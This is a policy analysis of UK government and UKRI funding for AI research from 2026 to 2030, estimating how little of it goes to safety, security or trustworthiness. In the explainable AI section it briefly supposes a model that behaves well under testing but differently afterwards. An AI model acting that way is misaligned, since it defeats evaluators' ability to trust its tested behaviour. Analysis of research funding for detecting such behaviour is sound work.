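In June 2025 the Treasury's Spending Review set research budgets for April 2026 to March 2030. Ministers have since said that UKRI's part of the settlement includes £1.6 billion for AI. The sum comes from two lines in UKRI's budget tables, and neither shows how much will go to research on safety, security or trustworthiness.

### From £86 billion to £1,584 million

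The review set aside £86 billion for public research and development across all departments. DSIT's share was £58.5 billion, roughly two-thirds. In October 2025, DSIT set out plans to divide £55.4 billion of this among UKRI, ARIA, AISI and others, and left the remaining £3.1 billion for programmes it was still finalising (DSIT, 2025). UKRI's allocation was £38.6 billion, which includes money for some work it does on DSIT's behalf but not for the programmes it runs for other departments.

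UKRI published its four-year allocations in December 2025. The two AI lines total £1,584 million, about 4% of UKRI's budget and a little under 2% of the £86 billion.

Two months later, the UK government repeated the figure in *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, its press release for UKRI's new AI strategy. David Lammy, as deputy prime minister, put it at "more than £1.6 billion". The announcement added nothing to the AI budget lines that UKRI had already published.

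### The four buckets

UKRI now divides its whole budget into four buckets by purpose. Three correspond to the government's priorities for research, and the fourth pays for what all three need.

| Bucket | Four-year total (£ million) | Main contents | AI line (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 14,484 | Block grants to English universities, applicant-led grants | None |
| Strategic government and societal priorities | 8,320 | Targeted programmes for industrial sectors and public needs | 1,133 |
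| Supporting innovative companies | 7,366 | Business grants, commercialisation of research | 452 |
| Enabling and strengthening UK R&D | 8,416 | Doctoral training, institutes, infrastructure, administration | None |
| Total | 38,586 | | 1,584 |

UKRI now publishes a budget for each research council's applicant-led grants but not for the council as a whole, so comparing the new tables with the old ones can be misleading. EPSRC's line was £640 million in 2025-26 and is £292 million in 2026-27, but the second figure excludes the money EPSRC will spend from the other buckets.

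Each sector in the second and third buckets has a single programme under one executive chair. The chair for AI is Charlotte Deane of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). This should make it easier for applicants to work out where to apply. But the Arts and Humanities Research Council started BRAID as its own programme because it saw a gap, and under the new arrangement an idea like that will have to compete inside a programme led from EPSRC.

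UKRI also wants its investments in these two buckets to attract, on average, at least £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. If the AI lines alone had to meet that target, they would need to attract about £4.8 billion. Kendall (2025), who had succeeded Kyle as science secretary, told the Commons science committee that the government was extending the bucket system to the rest of DSIT's portfolio and to other departments so that everyone would understand what each investment was for.

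The target could disadvantage some research on trustworthy AI. A company may well help pay for a testing tool it can sell, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of how courts misread the output of facial recognition. UKRI can still fund such a study because its target is an average, but the programme's managers would then need more private money from other projects.

### The two AI lines, year by year

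| AI line (£ million) | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| Innovative companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| Both | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 | 1,584 |

The totals do not quite add up because UKRI rounded each number separately. For example, the four annual figures for strategic priorities sum to £1,134 million.

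More than 60% of the money falls in the last two years and only about 15% in the first, so the average of £396 million a year overstates what researchers can apply for in 2026-27. The later sums are the least certain, since UKRI calls its figures a guide and expects to move money as opportunities arise. UKRI's delivery plan for 2026-27, published in July 2026, kept the first-year totals for all four buckets but repeated that they could change during the year.

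UKRI describes AI as its biggest single investment area for the period. AI is the largest of the industrial sectors and technologies UKRI lists, but UKRI's block grants to universities are more than five times as large. In 2026-27 AI receives less than life sciences, advanced manufacturing or clean energy, and it doesn't become the largest of the listed areas until 2028-29.

The strategic AI line grows by slightly more than the whole bucket it belongs to. Between 2026-27 and 2029-30, the bucket's annual funding rises by £252 million and the AI line's by £254 million, so combined funding for everything else in the bucket falls very slightly in cash terms. Life sciences, for instance, drops from £286 million to £234 million, and a group of "wider priorities" that includes climate adaptation, space and food drops from £651 million to £510 million.

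AI's share of the whole bucket rises from about 7% to 18% in four years, which is a large shift. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025), an analysis by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), gives the rise as 15% to 32% of the bucket, but those are AI's shares of the part reserved for Industrial Strategy sectors. CaSE reasonably complained that UKRI had not explained how it chose the amount for each sector.

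### What the £1.6 billion includes and leaves out

The AI lines cover targeted grants to researchers and companies, and some work at institutes and research facilities. They also cover activity that UKRI will deliver for DSIT, and UKRI warned that these sums could change as plans developed. UKRI did not show how much of the £1,584 million is for DSIT activity. The split matters because DSIT would usually choose the targets for its share.

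Much of UKRI's AI research lies outside the two lines. Applicant-led grants have £3,338 million over the four years, including £1,170 million at EPSRC. One such grant to study why neural networks sometimes learn the wrong goal will not count towards the £1.6 billion. Most doctoral training and fellowships are in the fourth bucket, so a successor to York's centre for safety assurance might not count either.

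Research on AI security is especially hard to assign to a single budget line. Cybersecurity shares a £718 million line with semiconductors and advanced connectivity, and defence and national security has another £555 million. A project on protecting a military AI system from attack could reasonably fall under either of these lines or under AI. UKRI acknowledges in its AI framework that the £1.6 billion is only part of what it will spend on AI.

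None of the published tables has a line for AI safety or trustworthiness. The framework lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priorities but gives no funding figure for any of them, and there is no reason to think the shares will be equal.

The earlier programmes TAS, RAi UK and BRAID together had about £84 million, roughly 5% of the £1.6 billion for AI. UKRI could use that share to repeat all three by 2030, or it could spend much less on such work. The published budget does not show how much it will spend.

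A separate, protected budget line for "safety" would give researchers another reason to relabel their projects, but it would at least create a commitment that Parliament could ask about.

### AISI's £60 million a year

DSIT's October plans show that the £240 million for AISI covers four years, at £60 million a year, which its January 2026 update on the AI Opportunities Action Plan left unclear. The plan was therefore to cut annual funding by about 9% from 2025-26, then hold it there for three years. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025-26.

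DSIT explained in a footnote to AISI's line that the sum reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations". This is hard to reconcile with the update, in which the department presented the same £240 million as money to expand AISI's work. The footnote probably reflects officials' plans more accurately. In ARIA's footnote, by contrast, DSIT promised to look for chances to increase an allocation that was already due to rise from £184 million to £400 million a year.

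AISI's budget would equal about a quarter of UKRI's AI lines in 2026-27, falling to 11% by 2029-30. AISI would probably still spend more than UKRI on safety and security research. UKRI would have to devote 15% of its AI lines to the subject to match AISI's £60 million a year, and RAi UK, its largest such programme so far, has received £35 million in total. The comparison slightly favours AISI, because its budget covers its own staff and model testing as well as grants.

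DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) also guarantees AISI dedicated access to public computing power, but does not state the monetary value of that access.

### Supercomputers cancelled and restored

In March 2023 Sunak's government pledged £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations a second. By the end of the year the promises had grown to £800 million for a machine at the University of Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource.

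Labour shelved both in August 2024, BBC News reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million on a building to house its computer. The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported that an earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource was unaffected because the department had already distributed it.

DSIT said in its defence that the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion without ever putting it in a budget. Kyle later told MPs that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opposite number, said officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both men may have been right, because one year's underspend could have helped pay the early bills but would not have secured £800 million for a project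 lasting several years.

Ten months after the cancellation, the Spending Review revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million, £50 million less than before. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* presented this as a new commitment and did not mention the cancellation. DSIT expects the computer to start work in 2027, replacing the older ARCHER2. It will run conventional scientific simulations as well as AI. UKRI is paying for it from a separate "large-scale compute" line of £240 million in each of the first two years and £135 million in each of the last two, so none of the £750 million is part of the £1.6 billion for AI.

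The roadmap also promised over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". These figures are not comparable with the speed of an ordinary exascale machine, because AI calculations need less numerical precision. The government's February press release for the AI strategy listed £36 million for upgrading Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, and UKRI's fuller version also listed up to £250 million for renting cloud computing. Both sums are probably part of the £1 billion, because the cloud capacity is for the AI Research Resource and Dawn already belongs to it.

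It is less clear whether UKRI's AI lines include the £1 billion. The AI Research Resource was in UKRI's total in 2025-26, but the new tables don't give it a separate line. There are some signs that at least part of the money could be in the AI lines. The AI lines include work for DSIT, and the strategic line grows steeply, much as DSIT expects spending on the AI Research Resource to grow until it passes £300 million in 2029.

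But UKRI describes its own infrastructure spending as "complementing" DSIT's £1 billion, which suggests that the two are separate. DSIT's £1 billion could instead come from the £3.1 billion that the department had not yet allocated. The strategic AI line is unlikely to contain the whole £1 billion, because that would leave only about £130 million over four years for every other AI research programme in the line.

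This uncertainty greatly affects how much is available for grants. If the AI lines had to cover just the cloud capacity and the Dawn upgrade, nearly £300 million would go on computing.

AI safety researchers may get some benefit from these machines. Through one route to the AI Research Resource, scientists can apply for up to 10,000 hours of processing time over three months, equivalent to using 100 chips for about four days. This should be enough to run many experiments on small or medium-sized models. The government has also invited applications for 200,000 to a million hours, but that call was for its AI for Science programme, whose priority areas do not include safety.

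### The £137 million for AI in science

The UK government published its *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding, to speed up research in five areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The first project, or "mission", is to find new drugs faster. The government also wants more laboratories in which AI chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. A robotic chemist at Liverpool has already worked this way, running 688 experiments in eight days and discovering a new catalyst.

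Most of the £137 million is probably part of the £1.6 billion, though this is not certain. UKRI will deliver it under its AI strategy, it covers the same four years, and UKRI's AI lines include work for DSIT. But ministers drew the £137 million from what sounds like a separate £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. UKRI could also have counted drug discovery under life sciences, and the strategy assigns some of the work to the Sovereign AI Unit, which is not part of UKRI. Neither UKRI nor the government addressed the question when they announced the two sums together in February 2026, so it is safest not to add them.

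| Commitment | Sum | Inside UKRI's £1,584 million for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | No, it has its own line |
| AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion | Unclear, and at most partly |
| Cloud capacity for the AI Research Resource | Up to £250 million | Unclear |
| Upgrade to Dawn at Cambridge | £36 million | Unclear |
| AI for Science | Up to £137 million | Probably, at least for the most part |

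Very little of the AI for Science money is for making AI safer. The main exception is a plan to work with ARIA and others on a framework for safely using "AI scientists", systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The framework will cover biological security, since a system that can design a useful protein might also help someone design a harmful one. The government has separately funded 18 early-career fellows to study how AI is changing science, including its use in peer review. Their work bears on whether people can trust AI-assisted research, rather than on whether the AI itself is safe.

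If the £137 million is inside the £1.6 billion, then, it takes up nearly 9% of the total and contributes little to safety.

### The dispute over comparisons

UKRI told researchers in December 2025 that they could not directly compare the new allocations with earlier budgets, including its past spending on each sector. Yet it describes the £1.6 billion as a "record", which implies a comparison. The description is very likely correct, because UKRI's dedicated AI programmes were much smaller before 2025. But UKRI has not published an earlier figure on the same basis, so outsiders cannot calculate the increase.

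Even the growth of UKRI's total budget is uncertain. Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025) reported a 4.6% rise in 2026-27. CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) noted that the new total includes programmes managed for DSIT that the old one left out, so some of the apparent increase may be existing money that has moved. CaSE also expected UKRI's budget to be broadly flat in real terms in the later years.

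UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, replied to critics in February 2026 in *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*. He wrote that like-for-like comparisons are impossible partly because single programmes are replacing work that several councils used to run separately. He added that curiosity-driven research would stay at around 50% of UKRI's investment.

The curiosity-driven bucket holds less than 38% of the four-year budget. UKRI gets to 50% by leaving out the fourth bucket, which covers training and infrastructure, and dividing by the total of the other three, on the grounds that training and infrastructure support those three in proportion. A diagram that UKRI (2026) published in March gives the share as 50.6% in 2026-27. On the same basis, it falls to about 47% by 2029-30, because the curiosity-driven bucket stays flat in cash while the other two grow.

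CaSE's second objection, in *'High-level mapping' and past comparisons*, is that UKRI counts all of its quality-related block grants as curiosity-driven, although universities choose how to use them and may spend some on applied work. The criticism is fair. These grants make up about 60% of the curiosity-driven bucket, so how UKRI classifies them greatly affects the result.

UKRI eventually matched its old budget lines to the new buckets, but called the exercise illustrative. In its explanatory note, UKRI argues that a proper comparison would mean recoding old grants, at considerable cost and for limited benefit. That may be true of the whole £38.6 billion, but AI is a much smaller field, and UKRI has been able to sort grants by theme with an algorithm since 2024. An approximate total for past AI spending would have been useful, even with the gaps in UKRI's grant descriptions.

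### Paused grants and cuts in physics

UKRI had warned in December that some activity might pause during the change. By the end of January, the Medical Research Council, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and EPSRC had suspended some of their main funding routes, according to Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* (2026). The Medical Research Council's pauses were among the widest and included its grants for new investigators. The Royal Society of Biology (2026) and its partner organisations expressed "grave concern" in a letter to Chapman.

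The University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model* reported an eight-week delay to EPSRC's Prosperity Partnerships, which pair universities with companies. EPSRC had already paused its large programme grants in areas such as quantum technology, energy and manufacturing. Cambridge did not name AI among these areas, but a safety researcher who depended on a paused scheme would still have been affected. Even a short funding gap can be serious for a team whose postdoctoral researchers' contracts are about to end.

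Chapman told MPs on 3 February that UKRI had "not done a good job" of communicating the changes and that some schemes would return within weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts 'not well communicated'* (2026). He had argued in his letter that money for new curiosity-driven grants would increase as old commitments ended.

The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics as well as large shared facilities, has a longer-lasting problem because it must cut its annual costs by £162 million, relative to its forecasts, by 2029-30. Chapman attributed this to energy prices, exchange rates and an over-ambitious programme, and said it was separate from the new budget model. The council's core budget is almost flat, rising from £835 million to £842 million. In July UKRI promised to keep support for postdoctoral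 researchers in these fields at or above its 2025-26 level while it worked out a longer-term plan.

UKRI chose to more than double its AI budget lines while keeping physics on flat funding, though there is no evidence that it took money from physics to pay for AI. Ministers had encouraged such choices. When UKRI announced the allocations, Kendall defended them as "doing fewer things better". Paul Howarth, president-elect of the Institute of Physics, warned in Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) against hasty cuts to early-stage research that might not yield benefits for years.

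His warning also applies to some AI safety research. Work on the theory of how models acquire goals may have no customer and no obvious place in an industrial programme, so its best chance of UKRI funding is often an applicant-led grant from EPSRC. EPSRC's budget for those grants is £292 million in 2026-27 and £295 million in 2029-30. With inflation at 2%, that would be a real-terms cut of about 5%, while the AI lines more than double over the same period.

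## 2026: UKRI's AI framework and the first funding under it

UKRI published its first AI strategy, the AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework, in February 2026, two months after it set the budget. Charlotte Deane, who leads UKRI's AI programme, wrote the foreword. The framework covers six priority areas, each with aims for 2031 and a list of actions, but UKRI gives no funding figure for any of them.

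### Six priority areas

Most of the six areas touch on safety, security or trustworthiness, usually as a small part of something else.

| Priority area | Main aim for 2031 | Safety, security or trustworthiness content |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development | British leadership in several kinds of AI | Explainable AI, and systems that keep a person involved |
| AI in research | Faster science in every discipline | Reproducible results |
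| Skills and talent | More technical experts and leaders of AI companies | Responsible use of AI, careers for ethics specialists |
| Innovation and adoption | Economic returns and wider use of AI | Assured AI for defence, infrastructure and intelligence |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | Assured systems at work in regulated sectors | The whole area |
| Data and infrastructure | Fair access to computing and data | Datasets that respect privacy |

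Explainable AI belongs to both technology development and responsible AI, so anyone adding up spending by area could count a grant for it under either.

### What UKRI promised on responsible AI

UKRI has three aims for responsible and trustworthy AI by 2031. It wants regulated sectors to be using AI systems with "demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability". It also wants its studies to give policymakers and regulators better evidence, and Britain to be among the leaders in setting global standards for "safer, greener AI". It promised four kinds of action:

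- Bring researchers, regulators and users of AI together in single funding programmes, so that well-tested systems spread through regulated sectors.
- Fund technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, along with social measures for using AI well.
- Give the AI projects it funds tools and training for responsible development, and make these compulsory "where appropriate".
- Work with other countries on standards and safe practice.

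The tools and training could have the widest effect, because they would reach projects that are not about safety. A chemist who trains a model to propose new compounds might have to consider whether it could also propose poisons. UKRI already does some of this at the application stage, such as in its explainable AI call, where it asks every team how it will limit misuse and accidental harm. It has not said when it would make the training compulsory.

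None of the three aims includes a numerical target, so it will be hard to tell in 2031 whether UKRI has met them. A target such as "five regulators use tests that UKRI paid for" would be much easier to check than joint leadership on standards.

The emphasis on regulated sectors continues the approach of the 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators. That approach works better for a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can assess for a known purpose, than for a general-purpose model, which no single British regulator is responsible for.

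### Alignment, misuse and national security

Alignment and malicious use each appear only once in the framework, in the foreword, and not in the aims or actions for any of the six areas. Deane lists them there with environmental impact and regulation as issues that UKRI must "understand and take account of". A proposal on misalignment could still qualify as technical research on safety, but UKRI did not commit to seeking such proposals.

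The framework places national security under innovation and adoption. UKRI plans to work with security agencies to speed up the use of assured AI in infrastructure protection, intelligence and cyber defence. The main aim is to use AI to make the country more secure. Assurance should include checking whether an enemy could fool or take over the system, but the framework has no separate action on defending AI from attack.

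The framework also leaves out AISI, although UKRI and AISI have worked together on grants. UKRI may have meant to leave the risks of advanced AI to AISI, which would match how they have divided the work since 2023. If so, saying this would have helped applicants, because a researcher with a proposal on deceptive models can't tell from the framework whether UKRI wants it.

### The missing AI delivery plan

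UKRI promised in February to publish an AI delivery plan "shortly" and update it regularly. The promise was still on its website in August, and no separate AI plan seems to have appeared by early December.

UKRI does have an organisation-wide delivery plan for 2026-27, with a short passage on AI. In it, UKRI says the new programmes will finalise further investment plans during the year, so the AI plan may simply be late.

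In the passage on AI, UKRI makes some firm commitments. At least 90% of the doctoral students it funds should have access to suitable AI training, and it will open at least four new supercomputing services. For responsible AI, UKRI promises that BRAID will train small and medium-sized businesses and repeats its aim of joint leadership on global standards, but it gives no sum or target for either. Training small businesses is worthwhile, but it isn't research, and those businesses will still need someone to develop the tests they should run.

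Elsewhere in the plan, UKRI commits to at least five activities in defence and national security, with at least £20 million from partners over the programme's life. Some of these activities may involve AI, but UKRI does not say how many.

### The explainable AI call

In the summer, UKRI opened its call for research on explainable AI. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* describes the call as the first funding opportunity under the new AI programme and a pilot for a series that UKRI hopes to run if budgets allow. The call offers up to £10 million over two years, subject to approval of the business case.

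Explainable AI research tries to show how an AI system works and why it produced a particular result. UKRI gives five examples, but applicants may propose something else:

- Output reasoning explains a single result. A bank might tell a customer that its model would have approved the loan if her income had been £2,000 higher.
- Mechanistic interpretability traces a model's behaviour to the parts inside it that cause that behaviour.
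- Process examination follows the steps a system takes, including its written reasoning, the tools it uses and its exchanges with other models.
- Imposed explainability means designing a system so that people can follow it from the start, for example by building in known laws of physics.
- Uncertainty quantification measures how reliable an answer is and reports this to the user.

Mechanistic interpretability and process examination are the areas most relevant to advanced AI. If a model behaved well during tests but differently afterwards, its test answers would not reveal this, but its internal workings might. Its written reasoning might also help, provided it reflects what the model is doing. These two areas are the closest UKRI's new programme has come to research on misalignment. However, UKRI did not set aside any of the money for them, so most of it could go to other work, such as better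 explanations of medical scans.

UKRI justifies the call largely on economic grounds. It argues that worries about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have become barriers to using AI, and that explainability could remove these barriers and create new markets. Applicants must explain how success could serve the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Industrial Strategy, though UKRI accepts that the rewards may be distant and speculative. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because explanations, like assurance tools, will sometimes show that a product is not ready.

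The full economic cost of a project can be up to £602,500, of which UKRI will pay 80%, or £482,000. At that maximum, £10 million would pay for 20 projects, or more if bids were smaller.

UKRI wants speculative ideas and tells applicants that it does not expect them to achieve all their goals. It will not fund continuations of existing projects, and applicants must explain why their idea would not suit an ordinary grant. It particularly encourages early- and mid-career researchers to apply. This should help people with unusual ideas, who often do badly in competitions that reward a long publication record.

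The timetable is short:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Webinar for applicants | 8 September 2026 |
| Applications close | 20 October 2026 |
| Applicants review one another's proposals | November 2026 |
| Projects start | 1 February 2027 |
| Longest projects end | January 2029 |

The start date is only 104 days after the deadline. UKRI took a median of 127 days to decide on targeted funding in 2025-26 and is aiming for 120 this year, so it has to decide this call faster than its target. Successful teams will have very little time to hire anyone before the start date. UKRI partly allows for this by letting project leaders charge more of their own time than usual. But it will extend a project only for reasons to do with people, such as illness or parental leave, so a team that waits six months for a postdoctoral researcher could lose a quarter of its two years.

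Teams with promising results can apply for EPSRC's standard grants and fellowships afterwards. UKRI has not reserved any money for these teams, so good results could go without follow-up, as seems to have happened with AISI's Systemic Safety Grants.

### Applicants as reviewers

UKRI is using the call to test distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. It works in four steps:

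1. Each team names one or two of its members as reviewers.
2. An algorithm assigns the team about eight proposals from other applicants. One reviewer takes all eight, or two reviewers take four each.
3. The reviewers have three weeks to score the proposals and comment on them. If they miss the deadline without a very good reason, UKRI rejects their own team's proposal.
4. UKRI ranks the proposals, using up to eight reviews of each, and makes the final decision. It may depart from the ranking to get a balanced set of projects.

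Applicants get no chance to reply to criticism, and no panel meets.

Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI separates the reviewers into pools, so that the scores applicants give cannot affect the ranking of their own proposals. For example, it could divide the applicants into two groups, have each group review the other's proposals, and rank the groups separately.

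Distributed review helps with the shortage of qualified reviewers because the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 200 teams applied, they would write about 1,600 reviews in three weeks, and UKRI would not need to find any outside reviewers. Every reviewer also has their own idea about explainability, whereas not every reviewer in a general competition does.

But the method could work against the unusual ideas that UKRI wants. If the ranking depends on average scores, a proposal that all eight reviewers quite like will beat one that four love and four think is unreasonable. An ordinary panel could discuss the disagreement. And if a mathematician misreads a proposal about language models, the applicant can't correct the mistake. UKRI's freedom to adjust the final list may help, although its staff would need enough expertise to recognise a good idea with mixed reviews.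 UKRI's specialists in research on research will evaluate the trial, which should show whether these problems arise.

### Why mainly social or legal research is excluded

UKRI will not fund projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. It wants research that could have a visible effect on AI technology and on Britain's ability to build explainable systems. There is a case for this narrow scope, since the money covers only about 20 full-sized projects and BRAID and RAi UK have already supported a good deal of social and legal work.

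The rule would still probably exclude a project like PROBabLE Futures, which studies how police and courts interpret uncertain AI results, even though the project deals with one of the most serious ways an explanation can fail. An explanation is only useful if somebody understands it, and finding out whether a nurse or a juror does is a job for psychologists and lawyers as much as computer scientists. UKRI's description of the field includes how different audiences make sense of explanations, and psychologists and lawyers can join a mainly technical team.

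UKRI had taken a broader approach in 2021, in the TAS programme's call on responsibility.

### The laboratories led by Oxford and UCL

UKRI's largest new AI research commitment of 2026 is up to £60 million for two university laboratories. The original plan was for one laboratory. In March, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* announced up to £40 million over six years for research on basic flaws of AI models, such as made-up answers, poor memory and unpredictable reasoning. Ministers hoped the work would make future systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

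On 23 June the government named two winners and raised the total funding by half. Each lab can therefore expect about £30 million, a quarter less than a single lab would have received. Ntumba gives that figure for the Oxford-led lab in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*.

The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford AI researcher Jakob Foerster, brings together Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes three lines of research. The lab will look for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of training a neural network, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. It will also train AI to work alongside people, including as a partner in scientific research, and develop robots that can learn from limited data.

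The Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, led by David Barber of UCL, also includes Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. It will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Barber has said that current systems still give inaccurate answers and tend to have similar designs, and he wants to draw on other sciences to find new designs.

UKRI is releasing the money in stages. The original call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, offered a research grant of up to £6 million for the first 18 months and a training grant of up to £1.9 million for doctoral students. Together these make up the roughly £8 million that each lab is receiving initially. The labs have about £16 million between them, and the other £44 million depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. Under the original terms, each lab would submit a full proposal for a five-year grant starting in May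 2027, and an expert panel would interview the team. EPSRC aimed to announce the result by the start of February 2027.

The government presents the labs as part of the £1.6 billion for AI. But the labs are due to run until about 2032, and the £1.6 billion covers spending only to March 2030, so some of the £60 million will probably have to come from a later budget.

Safety is a minor part of the plans. EPSRC's only research priority was new work on the fundamentals of AI. It required responsible innovation throughout, but asked for attention to bias, privacy, security and ethics only "where appropriate". None of BOLD's three lines of research is specifically about safety, although the lab wants its systems to operate safely, and new training methods might make them more stable. SOFAIR's designs would be more trustworthy if they gave fewer wrong answers. By June, however, the government was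 putting more weight on making AI cheap and easy to adopt, while still promising that it would be more reliable.

The labs are committed to openness, and BOLD plans to publish its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outside researchers could then inspect the models closely, which would greatly help interpretability research. But nobody can recall published weights if a dangerous use comes to light, and neither UKRI nor Oxford explained in its announcement how the labs would decide whether a model was safe to release. The risk is probably small at first, because the labs will have little computing power. The original call guaranteed its single lab two million hours of processing time a year, equivalent to about 230 chips running continuously, which is a tiny fraction of what the leading companies use. The risk could grow if the labs achieve their aim of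 getting much more from limited computing power.

Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and an "AI ambassador" for the government, chaired the panel that assessed the bids. EPSRC wanted the labs to avoid subjects that companies were already pursuing, and she was well placed to identify them. Her employer could also gain or lose from the research, so it would be useful to know how the panel dealt with conflicts of interest.

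### The 20 Turing AI Fellows

The 20 new Turing AI Fellows share more than £39 million, or nearly £2 million each on average. Three hold Global Fellowships, which bring leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 hold Pioneer Fellowships, for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI in their work.

At least one fellow is working on trustworthiness. According to UKRI, Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. A dark matter detector may record huge numbers of ordinary events for every one of interest, so even a small rate of false alarms could produce a false discovery. Software that looks for rare faults in aircraft engines has a similar problem.

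UKRI also advertised the fellowships as supporting "nuclear safety", which here means the safety of reactors rather than of AI. The phrase refers to Thiago Sogo Bezerra's project at King's College London, which combines AI with new detectors to measure neutrinos (particles that reactors emit in large numbers) and could help people monitor reactors.

The Pioneer scheme exists to apply AI to other subjects, so most of the £39 million is probably for research that is not mainly about safety. Some of these projects, possibly including Monroe's, will still produce useful methods.

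### Innovate UK's frontier AI competitions

In March and April 2026, Innovate UK opened three competitions for what it calls frontier AI. It uses the term more loosely than AISI does, to cover any system that achieves the best results so far, or does something new, in a clearly defined area. A small model that predicts the strength of an alloy could qualify.

Innovate UK's *AI Champions* offered £3 million to small and medium-sized businesses for projects to show that an idea works, each costing £150,000 to £250,000. Successful firms may later be able to apply for projects of up to £1 million. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery* offered £2.5 million for short feasibility studies costing up to £50,000 each. The studies are meant to prepare groups of companies and universities for a second phase worth at least £50 million, with projects of £5 million to £10 million. The later phases of both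 schemes still needed approval when the competitions opened.

Both competitions have the same four themes: health, advanced materials, secure AI for defence and national security, and fundamental AI. Much of the defence theme is about using AI in command systems and underwater sensors rather than about AI security, though some of the work should make AI more robust against interference. Innovate UK rules out fully autonomous targeting. "Generalisable explainable AI" is one of three priorities under fundamental AI.

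Innovate UK has not promised to divide the £50 million equally among the themes or the priorities within them, and the best applications may well be in health. An equal split at both levels would give defence £12.5 million and explainable AI about £4 million.

The rules also make it difficult to fund safety research that benefits everyone. Applicants must estimate the size of the market they could serve and show how they will protect their idea from competitors. A firm selling a tool to test chatbots could do both, but a team that wanted to publish a better test for deception for every developer to use would struggle. Innovate UK also warned that applicants could have a 2% chance of success.

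The remaining competition, Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, offered £4.5 million for data that developers can use to compare AI models. It covers only health and materials and has no safety theme, although evaluation is central to AI safety. Winning projects will probably measure mostly model performance, such as how well a model predicts the properties of a new material. That is modestly useful for trustworthiness, because a buyer could check a developer's claims.

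### BridgeAI

BridgeAI, a £100 million programme that Innovate UK started in 2023, helps businesses adopt AI in sectors such as construction and food production. Its partners include the Turing and the British Standards Institution (BSI).

By the end of 2025 it had issued £74.6 million in grants. Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026), an annual report by one of the partners, puts the number of projects at more than 820 in its summary but 417 in its section on grants. That section also counts 824 organisations, so the summary figure may be for organisations rather than projects. If 417 is right, the average grant was about £179,000.

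Innovate UK describes the whole programme as promoting responsible AI, but the clearest examples of this are fairly small. BSI trained 171 small and medium-sized businesses in standards for managing AI, information security and risk, and gave 20 of them three days of individual advice. Advisers from the Turing gave 252 companies up to 16 hours of help each, on matters including governance. This work may well have prevented some careless uses of AI, but very little of it is safety research. The programme's headline figures do not separate spending on responsible AI from the rest.

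The scheme's future budget is unclear. Kendall said in June that the government was "expanding to £100m" the scheme, which was already worth £100 million (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). Digital Watch's *UK launches £200 million initiative to accelerate AI adoption across the economy* reported a £100 million expansion, which would double the budget. Digital Watch's version makes more sense, but the speech does not confirm it.

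### How much of the new money is for safety?

Neither UKRI nor anyone else appears to have published an estimate of the share of UKRI's AI funding that goes to safety, security or trustworthiness. The OECD's entry on the framework, *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), lists sums for computing and for AI in science but none for responsible AI.

The schemes announced in 2026 allow a rough calculation. The table leaves out BridgeAI, which predates them, and the later phases of Innovate UK's competitions.

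| Scheme | Sum (£ million) | Mainly about safety, security or trustworthiness? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI call | Up to 10 | Yes |
| BOLD and SOFAIR labs | Up to 60 | No, though reliability is one aim |
| Turing AI Fellows | 39 | At least one fellow of 20 |
| AI Champions | 3 | Partly |
| Frontier AI Discovery | 2.5 | Partly |
| Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets | 4.5 | No |
| Total | Up to 119 | |

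If Monroe's fellowship is of average size, it and the explainable AI call together come to about £12 million, or a tenth of the total. Almost all of that £12 million is for explainability, and none of the schemes is specifically about misalignment or the misuse of advanced AI.

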